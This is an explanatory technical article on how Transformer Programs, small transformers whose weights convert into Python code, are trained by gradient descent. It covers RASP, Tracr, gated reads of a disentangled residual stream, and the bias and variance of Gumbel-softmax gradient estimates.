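# How transformers that convert into discrete programs are trained by gradient descent

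## What it means to train a transformer that can be rewritten as code

A Transformer Program is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, whose trained weights can be converted by fixed rules into Python code that computes the same outputs. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduced the method. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside neural networks, usually reverse-engineer a finished network and get a partial account of it. Friedman and colleagues instead restrict the network before training so that they can convert all of it into code afterwards.

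The restriction makes training harder because a program consists of discrete choices, such as which variable or table entry to use, and these can't be changed by tiny amounts. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which relies on such changes. It estimates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error (the loss), then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

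### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input, which may be words, characters or digits from a fixed vocabulary. The simplest encoding of a token is a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 whose place identifies the token. With the vocabulary a, b, c, the token b becomes (0, 1, 0). Large models use learned vectors of real numbers instead. In both cases the network also receives each token's position, and every position has a vector that the layers update.

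Attention moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j is the score for that pair. A softmax exponentiates the scores for position i and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The head's output at i is the weighted average of all the values. If x stacks the vectors as rows, and W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices, the weights are softmax(xW_Q(xW_K)ᵀ), apart from a scaling factor on the scores. A feed-forward layer, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately.

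Each layer adds its output to the running vector, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream and treat as a memory that every layer reads from and writes to. A linear classifier then multiplies the final vector by a weight matrix to get one score for each possible output token, and the token with the highest score is the prediction.

Nothing in an ordinary transformer keeps the contents of this memory separate. Two heads can write to the same directions, and networks often store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) identify this entanglement as the main obstacle to extracting symbolic expressions from a transformer.

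### RASP: attention as a programming language

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) established the link between transformers and code with RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a programming language with one kind of operation for each kind of transformer layer. Elementwise operations, such as adding two sequences position by position, correspond to feed-forward layers. A pair of operations called select and aggregate corresponds to an attention head.

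Select compares a sequence of queries with a sequence of keys under some condition and returns a grid of ones and zeros. Take the four tokens "abbc", at positions 0 to 3. To reverse them, each position needs the token at the opposite end, so the queries are length − position − 1, which gives 3, 2, 1, 0, the keys are the positions themselves, and the condition is equality. To find repeated letters, both queries and keys are the tokens. In the two resulting grids, rows stand for queries and columns for keys:

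```
opposite end      same token
0 0 0 1           1 0 0 0
0 0 1 0           0 1 1 0
0 1 0 0           0 1 1 0
1 0 0 0           0 0 0 1
```

Aggregate takes a grid and a sequence of values. For each row, it combines the values in the selected columns. Applying the left-hand grid to the tokens gives "cbba", the reversed string. If a row selects several numbers, aggregate averages them, so applying the right-hand grid to 10, 20, 30, 40 gives 10, 25, 25, 40. Another operation, selector_width, counts the ones in each row. On the right-hand grid it returns 1, 2, 2, 1, which is how often each letter occurs.

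In RASP, even computing the length of the input takes an attention step. For a four-token input, every position selects all four positions and averages a sequence that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. The average is 1/4, and its reciprocal is the length, 4. Reversal in RASP therefore needs two layers, one to find the length and one to move the tokens.

Weiss and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers of the sizes their RASP programs implied. On reversal, the best one reached 99.99% accuracy, and its second layer reproduced the opposite-end pattern, but its first layer favoured the last position instead of averaging over all positions. On sorting, a one-layer transformer did about as well as one with the two layers implied by the program, apparently because it counted each letter of the small alphabet and worked out the sorted order from the counts. Although a hand-written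 program shows that a solution exists, it is a poor guide to which solution training will reach.

### From compiling programs to learning them

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a human-written RASP program into a working transformer without any training. The compiler traces the program into a graph of operations and works out which values each intermediate result can take. It then translates each operation into an attention or feed-forward block, assigns the blocks to layers, joins them into one model and writes out the weight matrices. Each intermediate result gets its own part of the residual stream. For example, in a program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that equal "x", the stream has 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input and two hold the computed variables.

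Unconstrained training does not preserve this tidy layout. Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled sorting model by training a single projection into a smaller residual stream, with all other weights frozen and a penalty for departing from the original layer outputs. The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals (1 would mean the same direction). The model appeared to have replaced a one-hot code for each token's target position with a single number. If gradient descent can alter the encoding even under these restrictions, a readable layout has to be imposed as a constraint on the model.

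Friedman and colleagues impose such constraints to work in the opposite direction from Tracr, learning a program from data instead of compiling one that a person wrote. No known procedure turns an arbitrary transformer into a RASP program, so they define a restricted family of transformers in which every member corresponds to a program. They train a smooth version of the restricted model, make its weights discrete, and decompile the discrete model into Python. Later work keeps this basic plan but changes the components. For example, the Discrete Transformer of Zhang and colleagues stores numbers where the original mostly stores categories, and they recover formulas for its arithmetic by fitting symbolic expressions to the trained parts.

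### The choices that training has to make

A variable in a Transformer Program is a named quantity with its own block of the residual stream, and most variables are categorical, with a fixed number k of possible values. Four kinds of discrete choice then define the computation:

- which variable a component reads. A one-hot vector called a read gate makes this choice; an attention head has three, for its query, key and value.
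- which key value each query value matches, stored as one row per query value in the head's predicate matrix.
- which position a head attends to, when it copies a category from elsewhere in the sequence.
- which of the k values a feed-forward layer returns for each combination of inputs, so that the layer amounts to a lookup table.

Training fixes the gates and predicate rows, but the attended position also depends on the input, so the model selects it again for each sequence.

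Even a tiny model has far too many possible combinations of settings to try one by one, which is why a gradient would be useful. Friedman and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that reads alternating letters and numbers, such as a1b2b2a, and must return the number that followed the last letter when it appeared earlier, here 1. The model has two attention heads, no feed-forward layers, and variables with ten values each. The first head chooses each of its three inputs from two variables, and the second chooses each of its three from three variables, which makes 8 × 27 gate settings. Each head also has a predicate matrix with ten rows and ten options per row, which makes 10¹⁰ settings per head. Together, these give about 2 × 10²² combinations.

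An argmax, the operation that returns the highest-scoring option, supplies no useful gradient. Suppose a head must read either the token or the position as its query, and the token is the right choice but scores 1.0 against the position's 1.2. The argmax gives the gate (0, 1), so the head reads the position. Raising the token's score to 1.1 changes neither the gate nor the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to that score is therefore zero, and gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to the slope, leaves the score where it was. Raising the score to 1.21 would flip the gate to (1, 0) and the loss would drop suddenly. But the slope is zero on either side of the tie and undefined at it, so gradient descent has no slope to follow toward the better choice.

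A softmax over the same two scores instead gives the token a weight of 0.45 and the position 0.55. If the token's score rises to 1.1, the weights become 0.475 and 0.525. The head now reads a blend of the two variables, and the loss shifts slightly whenever the blend changes, so gradient descent can use the slope of the loss to adjust the scores. A smooth replacement like this for a discrete choice is called a relaxation. Friedman and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax, which also adds random noise to the scores and has a temperature that sets how evenly the weight spreads over the options.

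No line of the extracted Python reads 45% of one variable and 55% of another, so training has to end near definite choices. The same learned scores produce three objects. The soft model is the network as it runs during training, with relaxed choices. The hard model is the same network with every choice fixed to its top-scoring option. The extracted program is the Python code made from the hard model. In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) measure all three separately, because good performance in one does not guarantee it in the others.

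The final classifier does not need this treatment. During training, a softmax turns its scores into probabilities, so the loss varies smoothly with its weights. Those weights remain real numbers in the hard model and in the extracted program. The code looks up a weight for each variable's value and each possible output, adds up the weights for each output, and returns the output with the largest total. Slides by Friedman and colleagues call the two parts of the model the "discrete feature extractor" and the "continuous feature classifier". To understand the program, a reader has to follow both the discrete rules, which can be read line by line, and the weighted sums that turn their results into an output.

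### Benchmark tasks and how to score them

Most experiments use small algorithmic tasks. The first seven below come from Weiss and colleagues. Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues added an addition task in *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, a student reproduction of the original study.

| Task | Required output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | the input in reverse order | abbc → cbba |
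| Histogram | for each token, how often it occurs | abbc → 1221 |
| Double histogram | for each token, how many distinct tokens occur equally often | abbc → 2112 |
| Sort | the tokens in ascending order | cbab → abbc |
| Most-frequent | each distinct token once, most frequent first, ties by first appearance | abbc → bac |
| Dyck-1 | for each prefix of a bracket string: balanced (T), incomplete but still valid (P) or invalid (F) |()) → PTPTF |
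| Dyck-2 | the same with two types of bracket | ({})(} → PPPTPF |
| Addition | the digits of the sum | 19+22 → 41 |

Addition also has a variant with hints, in which a letter before each digit marks its place. Lee and colleagues corrected two faults in the reproduction's data generator, which had encoded a whole answer as one token and limited the second number to a single digit. Addition scores from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

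These models are trained on short inputs. Friedman and colleagues cap sequences at 16 tokens for the bracket tasks and 8 for their other tasks, and they sample 20,000 examples per task and train on 16,000 of them. At this scale, a model can sometimes be tested on every possible input. Lee and colleagues, for example, ran histogram models on all 335,922 inputs of one to seven values drawn from six symbols.

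Token accuracy is the share of scored output positions that are correct, while sequence accuracy is the share of examples in which every scored position is correct. A model that sorts cbab into abbb gets three of four tokens right but the sequence wrong. Friedman and colleagues report token accuracy, which exceeds 99% on five of their seven tasks. Sequence accuracy can be much lower. In the best baseline programs of Lee and colleagues, histogram and sort score 100% on both measures, but most-frequent scores 82.89% on tokens and 16.45% on sequences, and addition scores 75.12% and 2.73%. The scoring on those last two tasks also counts filler symbols in unused output positions, so their token accuracy partly measures whether the model correctly predicts where the answer ends.

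Scores also depend on the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random initialization and noise. Friedman and colleagues train each configuration with five random initializations and report the test accuracy of the model that does best on separate validation data. This can hide large differences between seeds. In the baseline runs of Lee and colleagues, sequence accuracy on double histogram ranges from 32.0% to 97.5%.

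## A residual stream with separate variables, and the gates that read it

A component of a trained network can become a line of code only if its inputs and output have names. In a Transformer Program, the names come from the layout of the residual stream. Each variable has its own block of coordinates, and no component can write into another's block. Friedman and colleagues call this a disentangled residual stream.

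### Writing: a new block for each output

In an ordinary transformer, a component multiplies its result by an output matrix W_out and adds the product to the stream: xᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ + f(xᵢ₋₁W_in)W_out. Training can choose any W_out, so the outputs of different components can overlap. This overlap creates a memory bottleneck, as Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) explain in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*.

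A Transformer Program has no W_out. It appends each output to the end of the stream, so a layer with a single head h computes xᵢ = [xᵢ₋₁; h(xᵢ₋₁)]. Suppose that every variable has three possible values, and that the stream at one position holds the token b and the position number 2, counting from 0. If a head returns the first category there, the stream grows from six coordinates to nine:

```
before:        0 1 0 | 0 0 1
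head output:                   1 0 0
after:         0 1 0 | 0 0 1 | 1 0 0
```

Addition would give the same result if the stream had nine coordinates from the start and the last three were still zero. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that many theoretical constructions of transformers work this way, and compares them to a straight-line program. Each coordinate gets its value once, and every later layer can read it.

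The input supplies two variables, token and position, and each categorical head adds another. With L layers, H heads per layer and k values per variable, the residual stream of an attention-only model ends with (2 + L×H)×k coordinates. In the two-layer, one-head model that reads alternating letters and numbers, k is 10, so the stream has 20 coordinates at the input, 30 after the first layer and 40 after the second.

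A lookup-table MLP also adds k coordinates to the stream, and a numerical head adds one, because its output is a single number. Friedman and colleagues' best model for reversing a string has three layers, each with four categorical heads, four numerical heads and two MLPs, and k is 8. Its stream starts with 17 coordinates: eight for the token, eight for the position, and one that always holds the number 1, which numerical heads use for counting. Each layer adds 52, for a final width of 173.

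The architecture fixes in advance where each component writes, and the variable's name in the Python code reflects that location. For example, `attn_0_3_outputs` is the output of head 3 in layer 0, both counted from zero. Training decides only what a component reads and what it computes. No component can change or delete an earlier variable, so a useless one stays in the stream to the end, though later components can leave it unread and the classifier can give it weights that have no effect.

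### Reading: one gate for each input

If the stream holds m categorical variables, a read gate π is a list of m numbers, of which one is 1 and the rest are 0. The gate determines the component's projection matrix:

W = [π₁I; …; π_mI]ᵀ

Here I is the k-by-k identity matrix. The semicolons place the m blocks side by side, and the transpose stacks them, so W has mk rows and k columns. If v₁ to v_m are the blocks of the stream, multiplying by W gives π₁v₁ + … + π_m v_m. A gate with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere therefore copies one block exactly and drops the others.

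Take the earlier stream before the head wrote to it, (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1), with token b in the first block and position 2 in the second. Three different gates give these matrices and results:

```
gate      (1, 0)       (0, 1)       (½, ½)

W         1 0 0        0 0 0        ½ 0 0
          0 1 0        0 0 0        0 ½ 0
          0 0 1        0 0 0        0 0 ½
          0 0 0        1 0 0        ½ 0 0
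          0 0 0        0 1 0        0 ½ 0
          0 0 0        0 0 1        0 0 ½

result    0 1 0        0 0 1        0 ½ ½
```

The first gate reads the token and the second reads the position. The identity blocks all have the same size, so every categorical variable in a model must have the same k, even if some variables use fewer values.

The third gate can occur only during training, when a gate may hold fractions. Its result is hard to interpret because the meaning of a coordinate depends on its variable. The third coordinate means c in the token block and position 2 in the position block. After blending, the vector (0, ½, ½) could come from token b at position 2 or from token c at position 1. The nine pairs of token and position produce only six different vectors. A gate of (0.45, 0.55) would keep all nine distinct, but the head would still have to apply the same learned rule to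 "c" and "position 2" because both use the same coordinate.

During training, the stream keeps the outputs of different components separate, but a single block may still contain a mixture. If a head's value gate is split evenly between two variables, the head writes a blend of both into its block, and later layers build on that blend. When the gate sharpens, the input to those layers suddenly changes. Lee and colleagues point out that computations that worked with the mixture may then work less well.

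### Three gates per head

Each of a head's three gates has one trainable score per available variable, and training samples the gate from these scores with the Gumbel-softmax. In the trained model for alternating letters and numbers, the gates settled as follows:

| | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First head | position (0, 1) | position (0, 1) | token (1, 0) |
| Second head | token (1, 0, 0) | first head's output (0, 0, 1) | token (1, 0, 0) |

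The second head's gates have three entries because the first head adds a variable. On the input a1b2b2a, the first head copies the preceding token to each position, so the position of the 1 also stores an a. The second head starts from the final a, finds the position where the stored copy is a, and returns the token there, which is 1. In the extracted program, the projection matrices disappear and the gates become argument names. For example, the first head's query and key gates become the two `positions` arguments in `select_closest(positions, positions, predicate_1)`.

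With m variables to choose from, three gates allow m³ settings, hence the factors of 8 and 27 in the earlier count for this model. All heads in a layer read the stream as it stood before that layer, so they can't read one another's outputs. The options grow from layer to layer, and they grow quickly when layers are wide. In the reversal model, each layer adds six categorical variables, four from heads and two from MLPs:

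| Layer | Categorical variables available | Read settings per categorical head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 512 |
| 3 | 14 | 2,744 |

The most-frequent programs that Lee and colleagues inspected are larger, with 16 heads and 8 MLPs in each of four layers. Half of the heads are categorical, so each layer adds 16 categorical variables. In the last layer, each of a categorical head's three gates selects one of 50 variables. The head therefore has 125,000 possible read settings but only 150 trainable gate scores.

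The other components select their inputs from slightly different sets of variables. A numerical head takes its query and key from the categorical variables but its value from the numerical ones. An MLP in these models has two gates, and it can also read the outputs of the heads in its own layer because it runs after them. In the first layer of the reversal model, an MLP with categorical inputs already selects each input from six variables.

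In later layers, most of the variables a gate can choose from are outputs of components that are still changing during training. A gate in the third layer therefore has to favour one variable over others before their meanings are fixed. Even a first-layer MLP has this problem, because it can read the outputs of the attention heads in its own layer. First-layer attention heads avoid it when the input encoding is fixed, because they can read only the input variables.

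### Word embeddings made of several variables

For tasks with fewer than about 100 different tokens, Friedman and colleagues use a fixed one-hot vector for each token. This is impractical for ordinary text, because a single variable covering 10,000 words would need k = 10,000. All variables share the same k, so each head's predicate matrix would have 100 million entries.

Friedman and colleagues describe each word by several small variables and learn the word's value for each variable during training. Their best program for named entity recognition, which means marking the people, organizations, locations and other named things in a text, uses four variables with 32 values each. A word's embedding consists of four one-hot vectors placed end to end, 128 coordinates in all. This allows 32⁴, or about a million, combinations, far more than the 10,000 words in the vocabulary. It also adds many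 discrete choices to training, because 10,000 words with four variables each require 40,000 values. To give training a starting point, they initialize the embeddings from GloVe, a published set of 300-dimensional word vectors.

The learned variables don't have descriptive names, so a reader has to infer what they mean from which words share a value. In the entity program, one value of the fourth variable covers "Australia", "France", "Spain" and "England". Another covers "at" and "In", but also "Saturday" and "match". One head copies this variable from the preceding word. When the copied value is the second of these, it raises the score for a location, which makes sense after "at" or "In".

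A gate reads only one of a word's four variables. A head can therefore select a group of words, but it can identify a particular word only if no other word shares its value on that variable. If two words have the same value on all four variables, no later component can distinguish them. In a model that Friedman and colleagues trained to classify questions by the type of answer they call for, "when" and "date" both have the code 7, 6, 14, 6. This may do little harm in that task, since both words suggest that the answer is a time.

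Despite the coarse encoding, the program reached an F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) of 76.1 on named entity recognition. A standard transformer that also started from GloVe vectors scored 70.5, and a baseline that gives each word its most common label scored 66.2.

### The price in width and the gain in traceability

Separate blocks use space inefficiently. An ordinary transformer keeps its stream at a constant width, but a Transformer Program appends each output, so a variable keeps its k coordinates through all remaining layers even if only one head reads it once. The Discrete Transformer of Zhang and colleagues also appends outputs, but it uses less space by storing single numbers that take one coordinate each.

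The stream would grow much faster without the gates. Nichani and colleagues study a version of the separated stream in which each head appends a weighted average of the entire stream instead of one variable, so a layer with H heads multiplies the width by 1 + H. Starting from 20 coordinates, three layers of eight heads each would produce a width of 14,580, compared with 260 for a Transformer Program with the same number of heads and k = 10.

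Nichani and colleagues also prove that their version is equivalent to an ordinary attention-only transformer if the width can grow, so storing variables separately does not reduce what such a model can compute. The limits on a Transformer Program come from its other constraints, such as reading one variable per gate. An ordinary stream can also approach this separation if it is wide enough. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) trains a two-layer model with the same kind of growing stream and describes that stream as equivalent to a very wide ordinary one in which all activations are almost orthogonal.

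In one experiment, the separated stream made a network's wiring visible even without gates. Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on sequences in which each token depends on at most one earlier token. After training, the weights of each attention matrix were small except in one block. The first head compared positions with positions, and the second compared tokens with the tokens that the first had copied. This is the same wiring as in the letter-and-number program above, and gradient descent found it even though each head was free to compare any part of the stream with any other. But the task needs only one such comparison per layer, so the result is weak evidence about models with dozens of heads. A program also needs exact zeros, because even a small weight on another variable affects the output.

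The gates supply those zeros, so each head reads exactly three variables. A reader can start from a variable that the classifier weights heavily, find the component that wrote it, and continue backwards to the input. The extraction code uses the same links to label values. If a head's value gate selects the token variable, the head's output must also consist of tokens, so the program can print "a" instead of an index. *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) keeps both the appended outputs and the one-hot gates but changes the attention modules and the relaxation.

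Tracing a value to its source is still much easier than understanding a whole program. The classifier reads every variable in the final stream, so a count from the first layer can affect the answer both directly and through several later components. The most-frequent programs each have 96 components and more than 2,000 lines of Python. Lee and colleagues could explain particular wrong answers from these programs by following the variables involved, but they did not recover the full ranking algorithm.

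## How Gumbel-softmax turns a discrete choice into a trainable one

*Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) introduced the Gumbel-softmax for neural networks that choose between categories. In a Transformer Program, it samples every read gate and every row of a predicate matrix during training, and its noise varies which options are tried.

### Choosing at random by adding noise

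A gate that chooses among three variables might have the scores φ = (1, 0.5, 0), which a softmax converts into probabilities of about 51%, 31% and 19%. Sampling a variable directly from these probabilities would block the gradient, as an argmax does.

The Gumbel-max trick makes the same random choice by adding a separate random number gᵢ to each score and picking the option with the highest sum. These random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution. A computer can produce each one from a uniform random number u between 0 and 1 with the formula g = −log(−log u). For example, the uniform numbers 0.44, 0.72 and 0.26 give g ≈ (0.2, 1.1, −0.3). Adding these to the scores gives 1.2, 1.6 and −0.3, so the trick picks the second variable.

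To see why the trick reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly, let tᵢ = exp(−(φᵢ + gᵢ)). The highest noisy score then corresponds to the smallest t. Substituting the formula for g gives tᵢ = −log(uᵢ)/exp(φᵢ). The quantity −log u follows the exponential distribution, a standard model of random waiting times, so each tᵢ is a waiting time with rate λᵢ = exp(φᵢ). Option i wins at time t if its wait ends then and all the others are still running. With Λ for the sum of the rates, the probability density of that event is

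λᵢ exp(−λᵢt) × ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ exp(−λⱼt) = λᵢ exp(−Λt)

Integrating over all t gives λᵢ/Λ, which is exp(φᵢ) divided by the sum of the exponentiated scores. This is the softmax formula. In the example, the rates are 2.72, 1.65 and 1, so the first variable wins with probability 2.72/5.37, or 51%.

### Replacing the argmax with a softmax

The noise does not depend on the scores, so for any given draw of g the noisy scores change smoothly with φ. Only the final argmax still blocks the gradient. Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a softmax at temperature τ:

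y = softmax((φ + g)/τ)

With the scores and noise from the example, the sample y looks like this at three temperatures:

```
temperature    variable 1    variable 2    variable 3
3                 0.36          0.42          0.22
1                 0.37          0.55          0.08
0.1               0.02          0.98          0.00
```

The second variable has the largest weight at all three temperatures because the noise has raised it above the first. Extraction ignores the noise and picks the variable with the highest score, which is the first. At τ = 0.1, the gate therefore reads almost only the second variable during this training step, although the finished program would not read it. With these scores, the first variable gets the largest weight in only about half of the draws.

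The temperature affects how close each sample is to one-hot, but not how often each option wins. A softmax never changes the order of its inputs, so the winning probabilities stay at 51%, 31% and 19% however low the temperature goes. To make one option win more consistently, gradient descent has to widen the gaps between the scores. If nine of the ten options in a predicate row have the same score, the tenth must score 4.4 higher to win 90% of draws and 6.8 higher to win 99%.

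Without the noise, a low temperature would leave the lower-scoring options with almost no weight. A plain softmax of φ/τ at τ = 0.1 gives the three variables weights of 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005 at every step until the scores change. The third variable would have almost no influence on the output, so training would provide almost no information about whether reading it helps. When the noise is added, the third variable gets the largest weight in 19% of draws.

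### The gradient through one sample

The slope of a sample with respect to the scores follows from the chain rule. Let z = (φ + g)/τ. Differentiating the softmax gives ∂yᵢ/∂zⱼ = yᵢ(δᵢⱼ − yⱼ), where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are the same option and 0 otherwise. Raising φⱼ by a small amount raises zⱼ by 1/τ times that amount, so

∂yᵢ/∂φⱼ = (1/τ) yᵢ(δᵢⱼ − yⱼ)

This grid of slopes is the Jacobian of the sample. To get the gradient of the loss L, the network also needs aᵢ = ∂L/∂yᵢ, the effect on the loss of reading a little more of variable i, which ordinary backpropagation supplies. Combining the two gives

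∂L/∂φⱼ = (1/τ) yⱼ(aⱼ − ā), with ā = Σᵢ yᵢaᵢ

Here ā is the average of the a values, weighted by the sample. Gradient descent raises the score of any option better than this average and lowers the others.

Suppose the first variable is the right one to read and a = (0, 1, 1), so weight on either of the others raises the loss. For the sample at τ = 1, ā is 0.63 and the gradient is (−0.23, 0.20, 0.03). A step against this gradient raises the first score, lowers the second by nearly as much, and barely changes the third. The noise had put most of the weight on the second variable, which raised the loss, and the update makes that choice less likely.

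### What a low temperature does to the gradient

A nearly one-hot sample has a gradient near zero, because the factor yⱼ is near zero for the options that clearly lose and the difference aⱼ − ā is near zero for the option that takes almost all the weight. In the example, at τ = 0.01, the slope of the second variable's weight with respect to its own score is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. But if two noisy scores happen to be almost equal, both weights are near one half, and the factor 1/τ makes the slope very large.

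The effect is easiest to calculate for two options with equal scores. If the loss is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, raising the first score reduces the expected loss of a truly discrete choice at a rate of exactly 0.25. The following figures, calculated from the formulas above, show the estimates that single Gumbel-softmax draws give for this rate:

| Temperature | Draws in which neither option has more than 90% of the weight | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Largest possible estimate |
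|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.7% | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.167 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.248 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 0.250 | 2.0 | 25 |

At τ = 3, all draws give similar answers, but their average is less than a third of the true rate. This systematic error is called bias. At τ = 0.01, the average is right, but many draws are near zero and a few are very large. This spread is called variance. Even averaging about 66 draws would leave a typical error as large as the true rate. Jang and colleagues describe the same trade-off and recommend starting at a high temperature and lowering it to a small but non-zero value. In their image experiments they lowered it no further than 0.5, whereas Friedman and colleagues lowered it from 3.0 to 0.01.

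With a more complicated loss, a high temperature can also move training in the wrong direction. Suppose the loss for a choice between two options is (y₁ − ½)². Both discrete choices give a loss of ¼, so neither is better for a program, but an even blend gives a loss of 0. Gradient descent on soft samples will therefore pull the two scores together to produce a blend, which no discrete program can use.

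*CO-BED* (2023) uses Gumbel-softmax to design experiments. Training was stable at fixed temperatures of 2 and 10 but unstable at 0.1, which the paper attributes to high gradient variance. At high temperatures, however, the soft model could overestimate how good its designs were.

### Soft samples and the straight-through version

Everything so far describes the plain estimator, which runs the network on the soft sample y and differentiates through it. The straight-through version rounds the sample before using it. At τ = 1, the gate in the example would read only the second variable, (0, 1, 0), instead of the blend (0.37, 0.55, 0.08). Rounding has no useful slope, so the backward pass acts as if it had not happened and uses the Jacobian of the soft sample. If f is the loss as a function of the gate and D is the rounded sample, the two gradients are:

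| Version | Gradient |
|---|---|
| Plain | ∂f(y)/∂y × ∂y/∂φ |
| Straight-through | ∂f(D)/∂D × ∂y/∂φ |

The straight-through version computes the loss on a discrete choice, so later layers never receive a blend of options. Its weakness is that its gradient multiplies two derivatives taken at different points, the loss's at the discrete choice and the softmax's at the soft sample. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (Paulus, Maddison and Krause, 2020) explains that the plain Gumbel-softmax gradient is unbiased for the soft model's loss but biased for the discrete loss. The straight-through gradient is not guaranteed to be unbiased for any loss.

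Rounding also doesn't solve the problem of low temperatures. *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017), which trains neural networks to communicate in discrete symbols, points out that with rounding, the temperature doesn't affect the forward pass but still controls the gradient. The gradient vanishes more often as the softmax gets closer to an argmax.

Experiments on other models do not consistently favour one version. Jang and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits and rounded all samples for evaluation. With categorical variables, the plain version reached a loss of 59.0 on predicting the lower half of a digit from the upper half, against 59.7 for straight-through. On modelling whole images, the plain version's loss was 101.5, against 107.8 for straight-through. Straight-through did better in *GeoMotionGPT* (2026), which converts human movement into discrete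 tokens for a language model. Removing the straight-through step raised the final reconstruction loss from 0.36 to 0.99 and left 323 of the 512 possible tokens unused.

The published method for Transformer Programs matches the plain version. Friedman and colleagues define the sampled weights as draws from Gumbel-softmax distributions with a temperature above zero, and they do not describe a rounding step. Lee and colleagues likewise describe heads that read a mixture of variables early in training. PyTorch's `torch.nn.functional.gumbel_softmax` returns soft samples by default and straight-through samples with `hard=True`. Anyone who reruns the released training code should check which kind it draws, because a straight-through run would use discrete gates from the first step.

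### The loss of a random program

A full model makes many choices at once. Friedman and colleagues collect all the scores into one set of parameters, Φ, which defines a probability for every possible setting θ of the gates and predicate rows. The choices are independent, so the probability of a setting is the product of the probabilities of its individual choices. In statistical terms, p(θ | Φ) is a product of categorical distributions. Training minimizes the expected loss of a setting drawn at random:

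L(Φ) = E_θ [ E_(w,y) [ −log p(y | w; θ) ] ]

The inner average runs over training examples with input w and correct answer y. The term −log p(y | w; θ) is 0 if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The outer average runs over settings θ.

A random mixture of programs can't achieve a lower value of this objective than the best single program. If all choices but one keep their current probabilities, the expected loss is a weighted average over the options for the remaining choice, so moving all the weight to the best option can't increase it. Repeating this for each choice in turn leads to a single program at least as good as the mixture. This argument applies to discrete samples, but with soft samples a blend can have a lower loss than every program, as the (y₁ − ½)² example shows.

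The outer average is impossible to compute exactly even for the small letter-and-number model, with its 2 × 10²² settings. Friedman and colleagues approximate it with S random samples per training step:

L(Φ) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ E_(w,y) [ −log p(y | w; θₛ) ]

They set S = 1, so each update depends on one noisy version of the whole network.

An older approach, called the score-function estimator or REINFORCE, avoids both blended choices and biased gradients. It runs the model with discrete samples and makes each sampled choice more or less likely depending on the loss. But it uses only the value of the loss, not the slopes inside the network, so it cannot separate the effects of many choices, and its gradient estimates vary widely. In Jang and colleagues' two experiments on digit images, its losses were 73.1 and 110.6, much higher than those of the plain Gumbel-softmax.

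### One draw for the whole batch

Friedman and colleagues train on batches of 512 examples. A larger batch normally gives a less noisy gradient because differences between examples average out. The objective limits this benefit because it draws a setting θₛ before averaging over examples, so all 512 examples pass through the same sampled gates and predicate rows. If the noise shifts a gate towards the wrong variable, it does so for every example in the batch.

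The following is a derivation from the formula, not an experimental result. For a batch of B independently drawn examples and one sampled setting, the variance of the gradient splits into two parts:

variance = V_choices + V_examples/B

V_examples is the variance between examples under the same setting, averaged over settings, and its contribution shrinks as the batch size B grows. V_choices is the variance between settings that would remain with unlimited data, so B does not affect it. For the two tied options at τ = 0.1, if all 512 examples have the same right answer and share one draw, the standard deviation of the batch gradient is 0.60, the same as for a single example. With a separate draw for each example, it would be 0.60/√512, or about 0.026.

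Paulus and colleagues prove that the variance of the straight-through estimator falls in proportion to 1/B when the B draws are independent. Draws can be independent in models where each example has its own discrete variables, such as a code for each image. In a Transformer Program, the gates and predicate rows are weights of the network, so separate draws would require a different set of weights for every example.

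Some of the noise does average out within a batch. During training, Friedman and colleagues also use a Gumbel-softmax to choose which position to attend to, for each query position of each sequence. The noise from this step differs between examples, so it belongs to V_examples.

Noise in the weights can still average out over training. With 16,000 training examples, 250 passes through the data in batches of 512 give about 8,000 updates, each with a new draw. The optimizer, Adam, also bases each step on a running average of recent gradients. Halving the batch size would double the number of draws per pass, but each update would then vary more with the examples in its batch. Raising S would reduce the noise from the choices directly, but each additional sample requires another run of the network.

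### Most samples differ from the most likely program

We can also derive from the same formula how often a sample matches the most likely program. The letter-and-number model has two heads, each with three gates and ten predicate rows, so it makes 26 independent choices. Suppose training has raised the probability of the most likely option to 0.9 in each choice. The chance that a sample picks the most likely option in all 26 is 0.9²⁶, or about 6%, and on average 2.6 choices go to another option. For half of the samples to match the most likely program, the most likely option in each choice would need a probability of about 0.974.

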